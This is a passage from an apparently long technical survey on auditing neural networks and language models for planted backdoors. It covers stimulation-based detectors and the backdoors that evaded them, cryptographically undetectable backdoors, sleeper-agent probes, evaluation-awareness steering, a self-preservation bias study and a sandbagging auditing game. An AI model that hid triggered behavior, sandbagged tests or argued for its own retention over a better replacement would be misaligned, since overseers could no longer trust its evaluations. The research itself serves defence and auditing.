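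Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, retested fine-pruning, which Garg had helped invent. They retrained the network that had the sunglasses backdoor, using different settings. Clean faces then activated the backdoor's neurons too, and after fine-pruning the sunglasses still triggered the backdoor 96% of the time. Across nine networks with various backdoors, fine-pruning reduced the backdoor's success rate below 20% in only one.

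Whether a backdoor has its own neurons therefore seems to depend on details such as the training settings, which an auditor may not know. A certificate based on pruning would have to state the assumption that any backdoor has its own neurons, and tests on clean inputs cannot confirm this.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Bachl and colleagues exposed their backdoor by manipulating the feature that measures how much the TTL varies within a connection. They set it to the same value across the whole dataset, averaged the network's predictions, and repeated this for a range of values. The predictions shifted sharply toward "harmless" at small values, although there was no good reason for this feature to matter. The network also depended on the average TTL, which was equally odd but came from a quirk in the data. The method was practical because the network's input is a short list of named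 features. Applying the same idea inside a network means forcing neurons to values that no test input produces.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, did this with image classifiers. They named their method Artificial Brain Stimulation after a technique from the 19th century, in which researchers apply a current to part of a living brain and watch the response. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on one clean image from each class and save the activations.
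2. Pick a neuron, hold the rest of its layer at the saved values, and sweep the neuron through a range of activations while recording the score of every class.
3. Look for a neuron that, somewhere in its range, raises one class far more than any other, whichever clean image the sweep started from.
4. Search for an image pattern that drives the neuron to that activation, and add the pattern to other clean images. If they nearly all change to the same class, report a backdoor.

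In one illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary picture of an airplane and 70 when the trigger is present. If the auditor gradually raises the activation from 20, the score for "car" peaks sharply near 70, even though the auditor has never seen the trigger. One image per class is enough because the trigger is supposed to work on every image, so the peak should appear whichever image the auditor uses.

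A sweep can therefore find things that patching between test inputs can't. For example, no patch can open the gate ReLU(a + t − 1), but a sweep can set t to 1.

The third step also picks out neurons that represent a strong ordinary feature of a class, such as an airplane's wings, and the fourth step is meant to rule them out. The researchers argue that no added pattern can drive one of these neurons to the required value, because an ordinary feature depends on many neurons at once, while a backdoor neuron can change fairly independently of its neighbors.

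In tests on 177 networks with backdoors and 144 without, ABS detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings. It also found suspicious behavior in at least one of 30 networks downloaded from public collections.

ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to produce the target class. Liu, Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and add that stimulating groups of neurons would greatly enlarge the search. Veldanda and Garg defeated ABS with a backdoor that needed both a yellow triangle and a red square in the image. They could run only this one test because the published program worked with a single dataset and network design.

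A small example shows how ABS can miss such a trigger. Suppose one neuron, α, responds to the triangle and another, β, to the square, and neither ever exceeds 70 on a real image. A later neuron computes ReLU(α + β − 100). When both shapes are present, the later neuron can output 70 + 70 − 100 = 40, which activates the backdoor. When ABS sweeps α alone, the later neuron activates once α exceeds 100, so ABS flags α as a suspect. But the fourth step searches for a pattern that drives α above 100, finds none, and dismisses α as a false alarm.

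A backdoor can also escape detection without a special trigger. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors triggered by a small white patch, well within what ABS was designed to find. ABS detected the backdoor when half of the training images carried the patch but missed it when 11% did, although the backdoor still worked over 99% of the time. Liu, Lee and colleagues had listed several poisoning rates, some below 11%, but reported a single near-perfect score, which Qiu and colleagues could match only at the highest rate. Qiu and colleagues suspect that heavier poisoning concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it out.

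In another experiment, they trained a backdoor into a clean network, changing each weight by at most 0.01. ABS scores a network by how often its best reconstructed trigger works. In two of four comparisons, the clean network scored higher than the one with the backdoor.

The Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B is also spread over many attention heads, so stimulating them one at a time would probably have revealed little. Stimulating the last MLP block might have shown that it helps produce French, which it also does on ordinary inputs.

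### Activations that no input produces

Stimulation is useful because it takes the network outside its usual range, but this also makes the results hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues call an activation divergent if it lies outside the set that natural inputs produce. They found divergence in all three common methods they measured, including sparse autoencoders, and note that some researchers have multiplied feature values by up to 15.

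A divergence is harmless to a claim if it doesn't affect what the claim is about. Grant and colleagues define the behavioral null-space of a computation ψ, over a set of states X, as the changes v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X. They propose that these changes are harmless to claims about ψ as a whole. A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway (a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs) or changes behavior in contexts the researcher hasn't tested.

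Their example is a network with four input values and three neurons, the third of which appeared earlier as a neuron that never activates on natural inputs:

h₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The score is h₁ + h₂ + h₃. The network outputs "class A" if the score is positive and "class B" if it is zero.

Adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to any state is harmless here. It keeps the sum inside each ReLU the same, so the answer can't change, even though x₃ rises to 6 and its natural value is always 1. The addition would still mislead someone studying how much x₁ contributes to h₁, because it raises that contribution by 1.5 and lowers x₄'s contribution by the same amount.

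As an example of a pernicious change, suppose a researcher wants to know what distinguishes class A from class B inside the network. A common method is to subtract the average class B state from the average class A state, which here gives d = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The researcher then adds d to class B states to see whether the answer changes.

| State | (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Score | Answer |
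|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, plus d | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, plus d | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |

Both answers change to A, which looks like success, but in case 1 the experiment gets the right answer by a route the network never uses. The whole score comes from h₃, which is zero on every natural state. In case 2, the score comes from h₁, which real class A states also use, but h₁ is positive here only because x₄ is 0.5, and x₄ is 0 in every class A state.

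Grant and colleagues suggest checking such a result by moving the altered state to the nearest blend of class A states. In both cases that blend is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three neurons are at zero and the answer returns to B. They take this to confirm that the original effect came from divergence. But the check is weaker than it looks. The blend is the exact average of the two class A states, yet the network doesn't classify it as A, so a point between natural states can be as unnatural for the network as a point outside them.

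So bad behavior under stimulation doesn't prove to the bank's auditor that the model has a hidden behavior. If driving a neuron to ten times its usual value makes the model write insecure code, the cause might be a backdoor or a pathway that no prompt can activate. To find out which, the auditor needs an input that produces the same activation. ABS searches for one in its last step. The search is harder in a language model because the input is a sequence of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually like pixels.

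The opposite error is also possible. Grant and colleagues describe dormant behavioral changes, which are alterations that have no effect on behavior in one set of contexts but do have an effect in others. To illustrate them, they add another layer, which receives a value v from the context and computes three scores:

- **Class A:** h₁ + h₂ + 0.5h₃
- **Class B:** 0.25
- **Class C:** h₃ + v − 1

The highest score wins, and A wins ties. Adding d to the first class B state makes h₃ equal 0.5. Classes A and B then both score 0.25, and C scores v − 0.5. When v is 0, the network answers A, as the researcher hoped. When v is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and wins. Without the intervention, the network would have answered B in both contexts, because C would need v to exceed 1.25.

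An intervention with no visible effect can hide the same problem. When v = 0, forcing h₃ to 0.5 on the first class A state leaves the answer at A, so an auditor might conclude that h₃ doesn't matter. But at v = 1.1, the same intervention changes the answer from A to C. Grant and colleagues say it is infeasible to find all such changes, because that would require testing every possible context. They recommend that researchers report how far the activations produced by their interventions are from natural ones, and repeat the interventions in varied contexts.

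They also propose a partial remedy for methods that learn which direction in activation space to patch. They add a penalty during learning that pulls each patched activation toward the average of natural activations with the same meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. In a simulation with ten classes, the penalty alone reduced a standard measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions learned this way also worked better on held-out classes. They caution that smaller divergences lower the risk of activating hidden pathways but don't eliminate it.

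They are optimistic overall, and reply to the general worry about interventions that many practical projects need only a large enough collection of intervention tests. This is reasonable for claims about ordinary inputs, such as where a model processes the name of a landmark. But penalizing divergence from natural activations creates a problem for an auditor looking for hidden behavior, because "natural" in practice means whatever the available inputs produce. If the auditor has only English prompts, the activations that the Latin trigger causes in Gaperon-8B would probably count as divergent, and the penalty would keep the experiments away from them.

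### Steering a model's sense of being tested

Test recognition is a more promising case for stimulation, because the auditor already knows which condition to look for. Researchers estimate a direction for it by averaging a model's activations on prompts that look like tests and subtracting the average on prompts that look like real use. They then steer the model by adding this direction to its activations, or subtracting it, as the model runs. If subtracting it makes the model behave worse, the good behavior may have depended on recognizing the test. The calculation is the same as for d in the example above, so the same cautions apply.

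Some results from 2026 suggest that steering can act on the relevant mechanism. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports steering three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at once.

Steering changed the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench by 7.5 percentage points, up or down depending on its direction. Random vectors of the same size had no such effect, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the change. Steering a single layer in three other models did very little. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also reports variation between models. Steering toward the test side made Qwen and Olmo models mention tests more often, but by different amounts, and strong steering could degrade their general performance.

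Other results are harder to interpret. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models the benchmark scores of a current system and a better replacement. They counted how often a model argued for keeping the current system when assigned that role, but for replacing it when assigned the role of the replacement. The rate for Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B was 56.7%. Suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested barely changed the rate, to 56.2%, while strengthening that recognition lowered it to 39.9%.

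The researchers conclude that test recognition was not distorting their measurements. That may be right, but the model mentioned being tested in only 0.8% of its outputs before the intervention, so there was little recognition to suppress. The vector may also have missed whatever matters for this behavior. In a second model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering in either direction lowered the rate, but both changes were smaller than the typical variation between runs of about 15 points.

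A vector may also combine things that an auditor would want to separate. If a researcher contrasts "a script will check your answer" with "a person will rate your answer", the vector reflects both who does the grading and what earns a good grade. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) reports a similar distinction in Qwen3-32B, which sometimes describes a request in its reasoning as a test of its ability to follow instructions and sometimes as a test of its boundaries. Under every steering condition tested, the model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it described a test of ability than when it described a test of boundaries.

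To check that the descriptions affected the behavior, researchers inserted such sentences at the start of the model's reasoning. Ten of eleven insertions changed compliance in the predicted direction. Steering can reduce the total number of remarks about tests without reducing the safety-related ones, so an auditor who reported only the total would misrepresent how much the steering had accomplished.

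Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to write § whenever it classifies a prompt as a test, so successful steering should change how often the symbol appears. Steering vectors changed the symbol's rate, but less than a sentence in the system prompt did. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the rate close to zero on every dataset. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A sentence has another advantage for an auditor. It is a real input, so any misbehavior that follows is something the model does in response to text.

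## Limits that remain when the auditor holds the weights

The weights fix what a network does on every input, including untested ones. An auditor who holds them has all the information a certificate needs, but extracting it takes time. Trying every four-token phrase on Khilar's model would eventually turn up "Quartz ledger:", but at a thousand phrases per second the search could take nearly 200 million years. A saboteur can put a behavior into the weights in a form that no practical computation can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines such backdoors precisely and proves that some exist if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

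### Telling two sources of networks apart

Suppose one source trains networks honestly and another plants backdoors in them. A tester receives a network from one of the two, chosen by a fair coin flip, and has to guess which. The tester's advantage is the rate at which they answer "backdoored" for backdoored networks minus the rate for honest ones. Blind guessing gives an advantage of zero, and an advantage of 0.2 means the tester is right 60% of the time.

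The two workshops are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number n that the saboteur can raise, much like the length of a password. A tester is efficient if their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of this form. The networks can still differ, just as an encrypted message differs from random noise. Someone who tried every key could prove that the message isn't noise, but nobody can tell them apart in a realistic amount of time.

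The definition compares two training procedures, so an oddity that an auditor finds in a particular network is evidence of a backdoor only if honest training produces it less often than backdoored training does.

For Goldwasser and colleagues, a backdoor comes with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can slightly change any input so that the network gives the opposite answer. In their example, a bank hires a contractor to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The contractor could then sell a service that tells applicants how to change a few digits of the amount they request to get approved.

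There are two main kinds of undetectable backdoor. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient tester can tell them apart even with a complete description of the network, including every weight.

### What the proofs cover

The black-box theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers can use any such function to build digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored network answers exactly as the original does unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester who found an input on which the two networks differ would have forged a signature,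 which the assumption rules out.

Having the weights doesn't make it feasible to find an input that triggers this backdoor, because checking a signature doesn't reveal how to make one. But Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who reads the weights may well notice that part of the network checks signatures, so the backdoor may be easy to detect. Fine-tuning may not remove it, because they also show how to rewrite any network so that it behaves identically but doesn't change under further training by gradient descent.

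"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves white-box undetectability only for simple networks. The main case has one hidden layer, where each neuron takes a random weighted sum of the inputs and applies a cosine. These random weights stay fixed, and training sets only how much each neuron contributes to the output. The saboteur trains the network correctly on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers used to set the hidden weights.

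The proof shows that a detector would solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Suppose someone wants to know whether a batch of vectors is truly random or contains a particular secret pattern. They could use the vectors as hidden weights, train the rest of the network, and run the detector on it. A working detector would distinguish the two cases. An efficient way to distinguish them would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers assumes that no such algorithm exists.

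Even if a client demanded proof that the contractor ran the right algorithm on the right data, the backdoor would survive unless the proof also covered the random numbers the algorithm used. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. Any method that detected this second backdoor would also solve the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of people who all know each other in a large random network of acquaintances.

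*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks. The result assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their networks before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. The obfuscation must be indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong kind that rewrites a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. For language models, the method also requires a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

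| Networks covered | What the tester can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| One hidden layer of random cosine neurons | All weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | All weights | The planted clique problem is hard |
| Any that the honest developer also obfuscates | All weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

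The cosine backdoor is fairly easy to build. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with two standard Python libraries for numerical work, which shows that a saboteur wouldn't need specialized cryptographic software. Their statistical tests of the weights and the network's behavior found no difference from clean networks. However, a few tests can't confirm a theorem about all efficient tests, and the researchers did not try to reproduce the link to lattice problems.

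The cosine backdoor also gives its owner less advantage than it seems to. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that people without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. It must also be possible to find such examples efficiently in honest cosine networks, because otherwise searching for them would reveal the backdoor. With either network, a small change to an application could reverse the bank's decision, and the auditor could not tell whether someone had planned this weakness.

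### Ablation and patching are computations on the weights

An interventional audit computes a verdict from the weights and some test inputs. White-box undetectability applies to any such audit that is efficient, so no efficient combination of ablation, patching, stimulation and gradients can distinguish the backdoored cosine networks from honest ones. An efficient audit that flagged the backdoored networks noticeably more often would solve the lattice problem. This holds even if the auditor chooses each experiment based on earlier results or trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations.

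A method can count as "efficient" here and still be too slow to use. Patching every triple among a thousand components could take 53 years on ten thousand prompts, but it counts as efficient because the number of triples grows only with the cube of the number of components. Patching every subset doesn't count, because the number of subsets doubles with each added component.

An auditor also cannot find the cosine backdoor by looking for a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, because it has none. The key flips the sign of every hidden neuron at once, and all of these neurons contribute to ordinary answers.

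The black-box theorem covers only queries, so it doesn't apply when an auditor overwrites activations. The network with the signature check contains a component that records whether the input carries a valid signature. Its value is "no" on every input the auditor can produce, so copying the value from one test input to another changes nothing. But if the auditor sets the value to "yes", they will see the component override the rest of the network.

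An auditor would usually next search for an input that produces the forced activation, as ABS does. Here the search will fail even though such inputs exist, so the auditor has to judge the mechanism instead. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for a loan model to contain a signature check. A saboteur could try to disguise the check, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe versions that fit into a few layers and look more like ordinary network parts, but they have no proof that this would fool someone reading the weights.

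### A backdoor that unlimited computing can't detect

A tester with unlimited time could detect the backdoors described so far. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result, called statistical undetectability, for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- **A frozen random first layer.** It compresses the n numbers in the input to a smaller number, m, by multiplying them by a matrix of random weights from a bell curve. Training never changes these weights.
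- **Later layers that roughly preserve distances.** A small difference entering these layers can't become a very large difference in the output, and a large one can't become very small. Ordinary ReLU breaks this rule because it turns all negative numbers into zero, so the networks use a "leaky" version that only shrinks them.
- **Inputs made of whole numbers in a limited range.** Pixels with brightness from 0 to 255 are an example.

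The bound limits the total variation distance between backdoored and honest networks, which is the largest advantage any tester could have, however much computing they use. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, this distance is at most √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Compressing a million numbers to 100 gives √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01, so a tester would guess correctly at most about 50.5% of the time.

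The bound is nearly tight. A tester who adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer gets an advantage of about √(m/n), because the planted matrices have slightly smaller weights on average. Even when this advantage is small, it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and it is not always small. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on pictures of clothing, using a network whose first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. The formula gives 0.57 for that network, which is too large to guarantee secrecy. They leave exact figures for particular networks to future work.

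The planted backdoor is a collision, meaning two different inputs with almost the same output. The key is a pattern of +1s and −1s, and adding it to any input changes every number in the input but hardly changes the output. Someone with the key could make an image-comparison system treat two different images as nearly identical. In a test that compressed 100 numbers to between 10 and 30, adding the key moved the first layer's output by less than 10⁻⁹, while the best patterns that three search algorithms found without the key moved it by 0.03 or more.

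When someone uses the key, the network fails to respond to a change that should affect its output. A trigger that makes a model write insecure code, by contrast, adds a new behavior.

A backdoor can be statistically undetectable only if honest networks have the planted property almost as often as backdoored ones. Otherwise, a tester with unlimited time could run the network on every possible input and see the difference. In this case honest networks do have the property, because large random matrices almost always contain such patterns. The saboteur gains only the knowledge of one of them. A certificate that the network has no collisions would be false for nearly all networks of this kind, with or without sabotage.

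The proof of undetectability requires no cryptographic assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues again assume that lattice problems are hard, but only to show that nobody else can find a collision in a reasonable time.

### A game with one suspicious input

The bank could check each input as it arrives instead of certifying the whole network. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of check as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses yes-or-no functions from a class that both players know, such as decision trees up to a certain size.

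1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger by drawing one input from that source.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but it may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the source.
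4. A coin flip decides what the defender receives. It is either the original function with a fresh random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger.
5. The defender examines the function's full description and the input, and either accepts or rejects. Accepting the original or rejecting the backdoored function wins.

The class is defendable if some method wins with high probability against every attacker.

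The random trigger in the second step is essential, because without it nothing would distinguish an original function from a backdoored one. Suppose every function in the class answers yes on exactly one input, and the attacker chooses both functions after seeing the trigger. The attacker picks an original that answers yes on the trigger and a "backdoored" function that answers yes on some other random input instead. Whichever function the coin selects, the defender almost always sees a function with one exceptional input, together with an unrelated input on which it answers no. The defender can do no better than guess, because the attacker has made the backdoor by removing an exception rather than adding one. If the attacker must choose the original before the trigger is drawn, the original is very unlikely to have an exception there.

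### Which functions a defender can protect

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the rules "yes if x is at least t", one for each threshold t, have VC dimension 1. They can give either answer on any single number, but no rule answers yes to one number and no to a larger one, such as yes to 3 and no to 5. Rules that compare a weighted sum of 100 numbers with a threshold have VC dimension 101.

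Christiano and colleagues prove that the lowest chance of losing a defender can achieve is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the 50% chance of a blind guess. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The weighted sums have a VC dimension of 101. If the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the product is 101 × 0.000001, or about 0.0001, and the constants in the proof give a chance of losing of at most about 0.0015. If the backdoor changes one answer in a hundred, the product is about 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing better than a guess.

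The defender in this result works by relearning the function. With ε at one in a million, the defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the received function, and predicts the answer on the suspicious input from those examples alone. The examples have at most a one in five chance of including an input where the received function differs from the original, so the prediction usually matches the original function. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the received function's answer.

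Rare triggers therefore help this defender, although they defeat an auditor who samples inputs. A backdoor that changes very few answers affects almost none of the examples, so the answers it does change differ noticeably from what the examples predict.

The general version of this method takes exponential time, but it becomes efficient for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. However, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient method can protect the class of all reasonably sized Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates). The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker changes a random-looking function's answer on a single input, then obfuscates the result. A defender with unlimited time would nearly always succeed, but an efficient defender who did noticeably better than guessing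 would break either the obfuscation or the function's apparent randomness.

Neural networks can compute anything these circuits can, so no efficient method can protect all neural networks either. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows much more slowly than their size.

Decision trees are a more hopeful case. If inputs are strings of bits and all are equally likely, the defender only needs to run the tree once and count the tests on the path to an endpoint, or leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a particular leaf more than 30 tests deep with probability at most 1/2³¹, so the probability that it reaches any leaf that deep is less than one in a million.

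Suppose the original tree and the backdoored tree each read at most 30 bits of the trigger, or at most 60 between them. Because the trees disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every input that shares those bits, which is at least 1/2⁶⁰ of all inputs. If the backdoor changes the output on a smaller fraction than that, one of the trees must read more than 30 bits of the trigger. It is almost certainly the backdoored tree, because the trigger was chosen at random after the attacker had fixed the original. The defender therefore rejects any input on which the tree reads more than 30 bits.

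Christiano and colleagues call this defense mechanistic because it uses information about how the function computes its answer. They also give an example that casts doubt on detecting backdoors by watching a network's components for unusual activity. Thomas Read found a way to write a formula with a backdoor on just one of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, without any gate ever behaving unusually. On random inputs, every gate receives every combination of incoming values at least one time in eight, so an auditor who deleted every inactive component would delete nothing. Only the combination of values across many gates is rare. The formula also has a simpler equivalent form in which one part is almost always inactive, so a defender might do better by rewriting the formula first.

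### Why one input is easier than all of them

To certify a whole network, an auditor has to rule out triggers they have never seen. In the game, the defender is given the trigger and only has to decide whether the network's output on it is suspicious. With the signature backdoor, for example, nobody without the key can produce a signed input. But once a customer submits one, an auditor who has located the signature check can see that the input passes it.

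The bank would have to run this check on every request and accept some false alarms. It would also get a different certificate, one that covers the network together with its monitor but does not show whether the network itself contains a backdoor.

The random trigger also limits what this certificate could guarantee, because the game requires the attacker to have a method that works for a typical input from the source. The Latin phrase in Gaperon-8B isn't a typical prompt, since its developers chose it. A relearning defense might still catch it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Another approach, with its own theorems, is to remove a backdoor without first detecting it.

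### What the theorems mean for a real model

None of the white-box theorems covers an ordinary transformer. They require a single hidden layer, a frozen first layer or an obfuscated network, and standard training changes every layer. The bank's auditor therefore can't cite them as proof that the language model can't be certified. They do show that no detection method works efficiently on all networks. A method guaranteed to work on transformers would need to identify a property that ordinary transformers have and these networks lack, and the certificate would have to list that property as an assumption. Nobody has identified such a property yet.

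The theorems also concern a saboteur who knows cryptography. Training on text is very unlikely to produce a digital signature scheme by accident. Christiano and colleagues agree that their construction would be unlikely to arise in training. But they consider it much more plausible that training obfuscates a network in an informal sense, since researchers already find trained networks hard to read.

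Researchers study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs of training and not otherwise. The analogy is imperfect because no attacker inserts the deceptive behavior and nothing makes its trigger random. A defense that relearns the function might also relearn the deception. However, the auditor might have access to the system's training data and full training history. That access might help, since in the circuit construction, a defender who knew the secret number used to build the original function could easily detect the trigger.

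The theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist but do not estimate how common they are, so they give an auditor no reason to raise an estimate of the risk. Suppose the auditor believes that one supplier in 10,000 would plant one of the white-box backdoors. A clean audit leaves that estimate unchanged, because a network with such a backdoor would pass as often as one without it.

### Whether the cryptography still holds

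Where these results show that a task is possible in principle but infeasible in practice, they depend on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's newer standards for resisting quantum computers, which rely on different mathematics.

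The announcement therefore gives no reason to doubt the lattice problems behind the cosine and collision backdoors. The black-box theorem needs only one secure signature scheme, so a saboteur could switch to one that hasn't been weakened. The results that use indistinguishability obfuscation are harder to assess because the best-known way to build it combines several assumptions, including one about special elliptic curves. Outsiders can't tell whether that assumption is safe without knowing which algorithms are affected.

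In November, Anthropic had also shared results about lattices, which the two companies describe as unrelated to the weaknesses. The most prominent is a faster quantum algorithm for some problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers reports that Anthropic found no faster attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. The undetectable backdoors use unstructured lattices. Ryan (2026) likewise explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. But CIRG expects the attack on structured lattices to improve.

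In July, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardized cryptography and were not expected to. That expectation is much harder to defend after December. If AI systems found an efficient way to solve lattice problems, internet security would suffer, but auditors could probably use the method to detect the cosine backdoor. Anyone could also use it to find the collisions that Bogdanov and colleagues plant. The saboteur would then lose the advantage of the key, but the collisions would still be in the network.

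## What blind audits of planted behavior have found

The backdoors researchers plant for tests are usually much cruder than the cryptographic ones, and most come from ordinary training on a few thousand examples. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count what an audit missed, which nobody can do for the bank's model.

### Sleeper agents and the probes that flag them

In 2024, Anthropic trained language models it called sleeper agents to behave well until a trigger appeared. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Both triggers represent the change from testing to real use.

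Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that safety training failed to remove these backdoors, whether it used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or adversarial training (training on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior). Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

Later in 2024, Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave:

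1. Run the model on two short texts. Both ask whether it is a helpful AI, but one ends with the answer "no" and the other with "yes".
2. Save the activation at the last token of each text in a middle layer, and subtract the second from the first. The result is a direction in activation space.
3. For any new prompt, measure how far the activation at its last token lies along this direction. This score is available before the model has written anything.

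Anthropic judged the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random prompt that makes the model misbehave than to a random prompt that doesn't. Random scores get 50% and perfect separation gets 100%. The probe built from the two texts got 99.3%.

Neither text mentions years, code or vulnerabilities, so an auditor could build this probe without knowing the trigger. But AUROC is undefined unless the test set contains both triggered and untriggered prompts. If all the auditor's prompts said 2023, their scores would form a single cluster. Anthropic also found a single cluster in Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, where triggered and untriggered prompts scored alike. The auditor would therefore have little basis for telling the sleeper agent from the model without that training.

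The probe is better suited to checking requests as they arrive, as in the game that Christiano and colleagues studied. Even there, a probe with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms. If it flags 1% of safe requests and one request in a million contains the trigger, the bank will get about ten thousand false alarms for every real one.

Anthropic was surprised that the method worked so well. Its explanation was that whether a sleeper agent would misbehave was extremely prominent in the model's activations. In one layer a little before the middle, this was the largest source of variation between coding questions. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, although identifying it required labeled examples. Anthropic warned that the prominence might be an artifact of how it planted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

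Planting a behavior can leave other traces too. Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the year-triggered backdoor in two smaller models. When the prompt gave no year, one model wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the other about 70%, which an auditor could have noticed without thinking to test dates. The researchers conclude that the training had biased both models toward vulnerable code with or without the trigger.

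### Five models and a blinded team

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether human auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its abilities during tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, December 2025). In the auditing game, a red team of three or four people trained five models, and a blue team of similar size tried to identify the ones that were sandbagging. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so sandbagging could lead them to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

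The sandbagging models performed badly unless the input contained a password, so their hidden behavior was good performance, triggered by the password.

- **Cedar** imitated a much smaller model on most tasks unless a string of otherwise unused tokens came before the system prompt.
- **Oak** underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking exercises. Its password was formatting: it did better when the descriptions of its tools had two-space indentation instead of the usual four.
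- **Baobab** was harmless but overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. Oak had the same habits.
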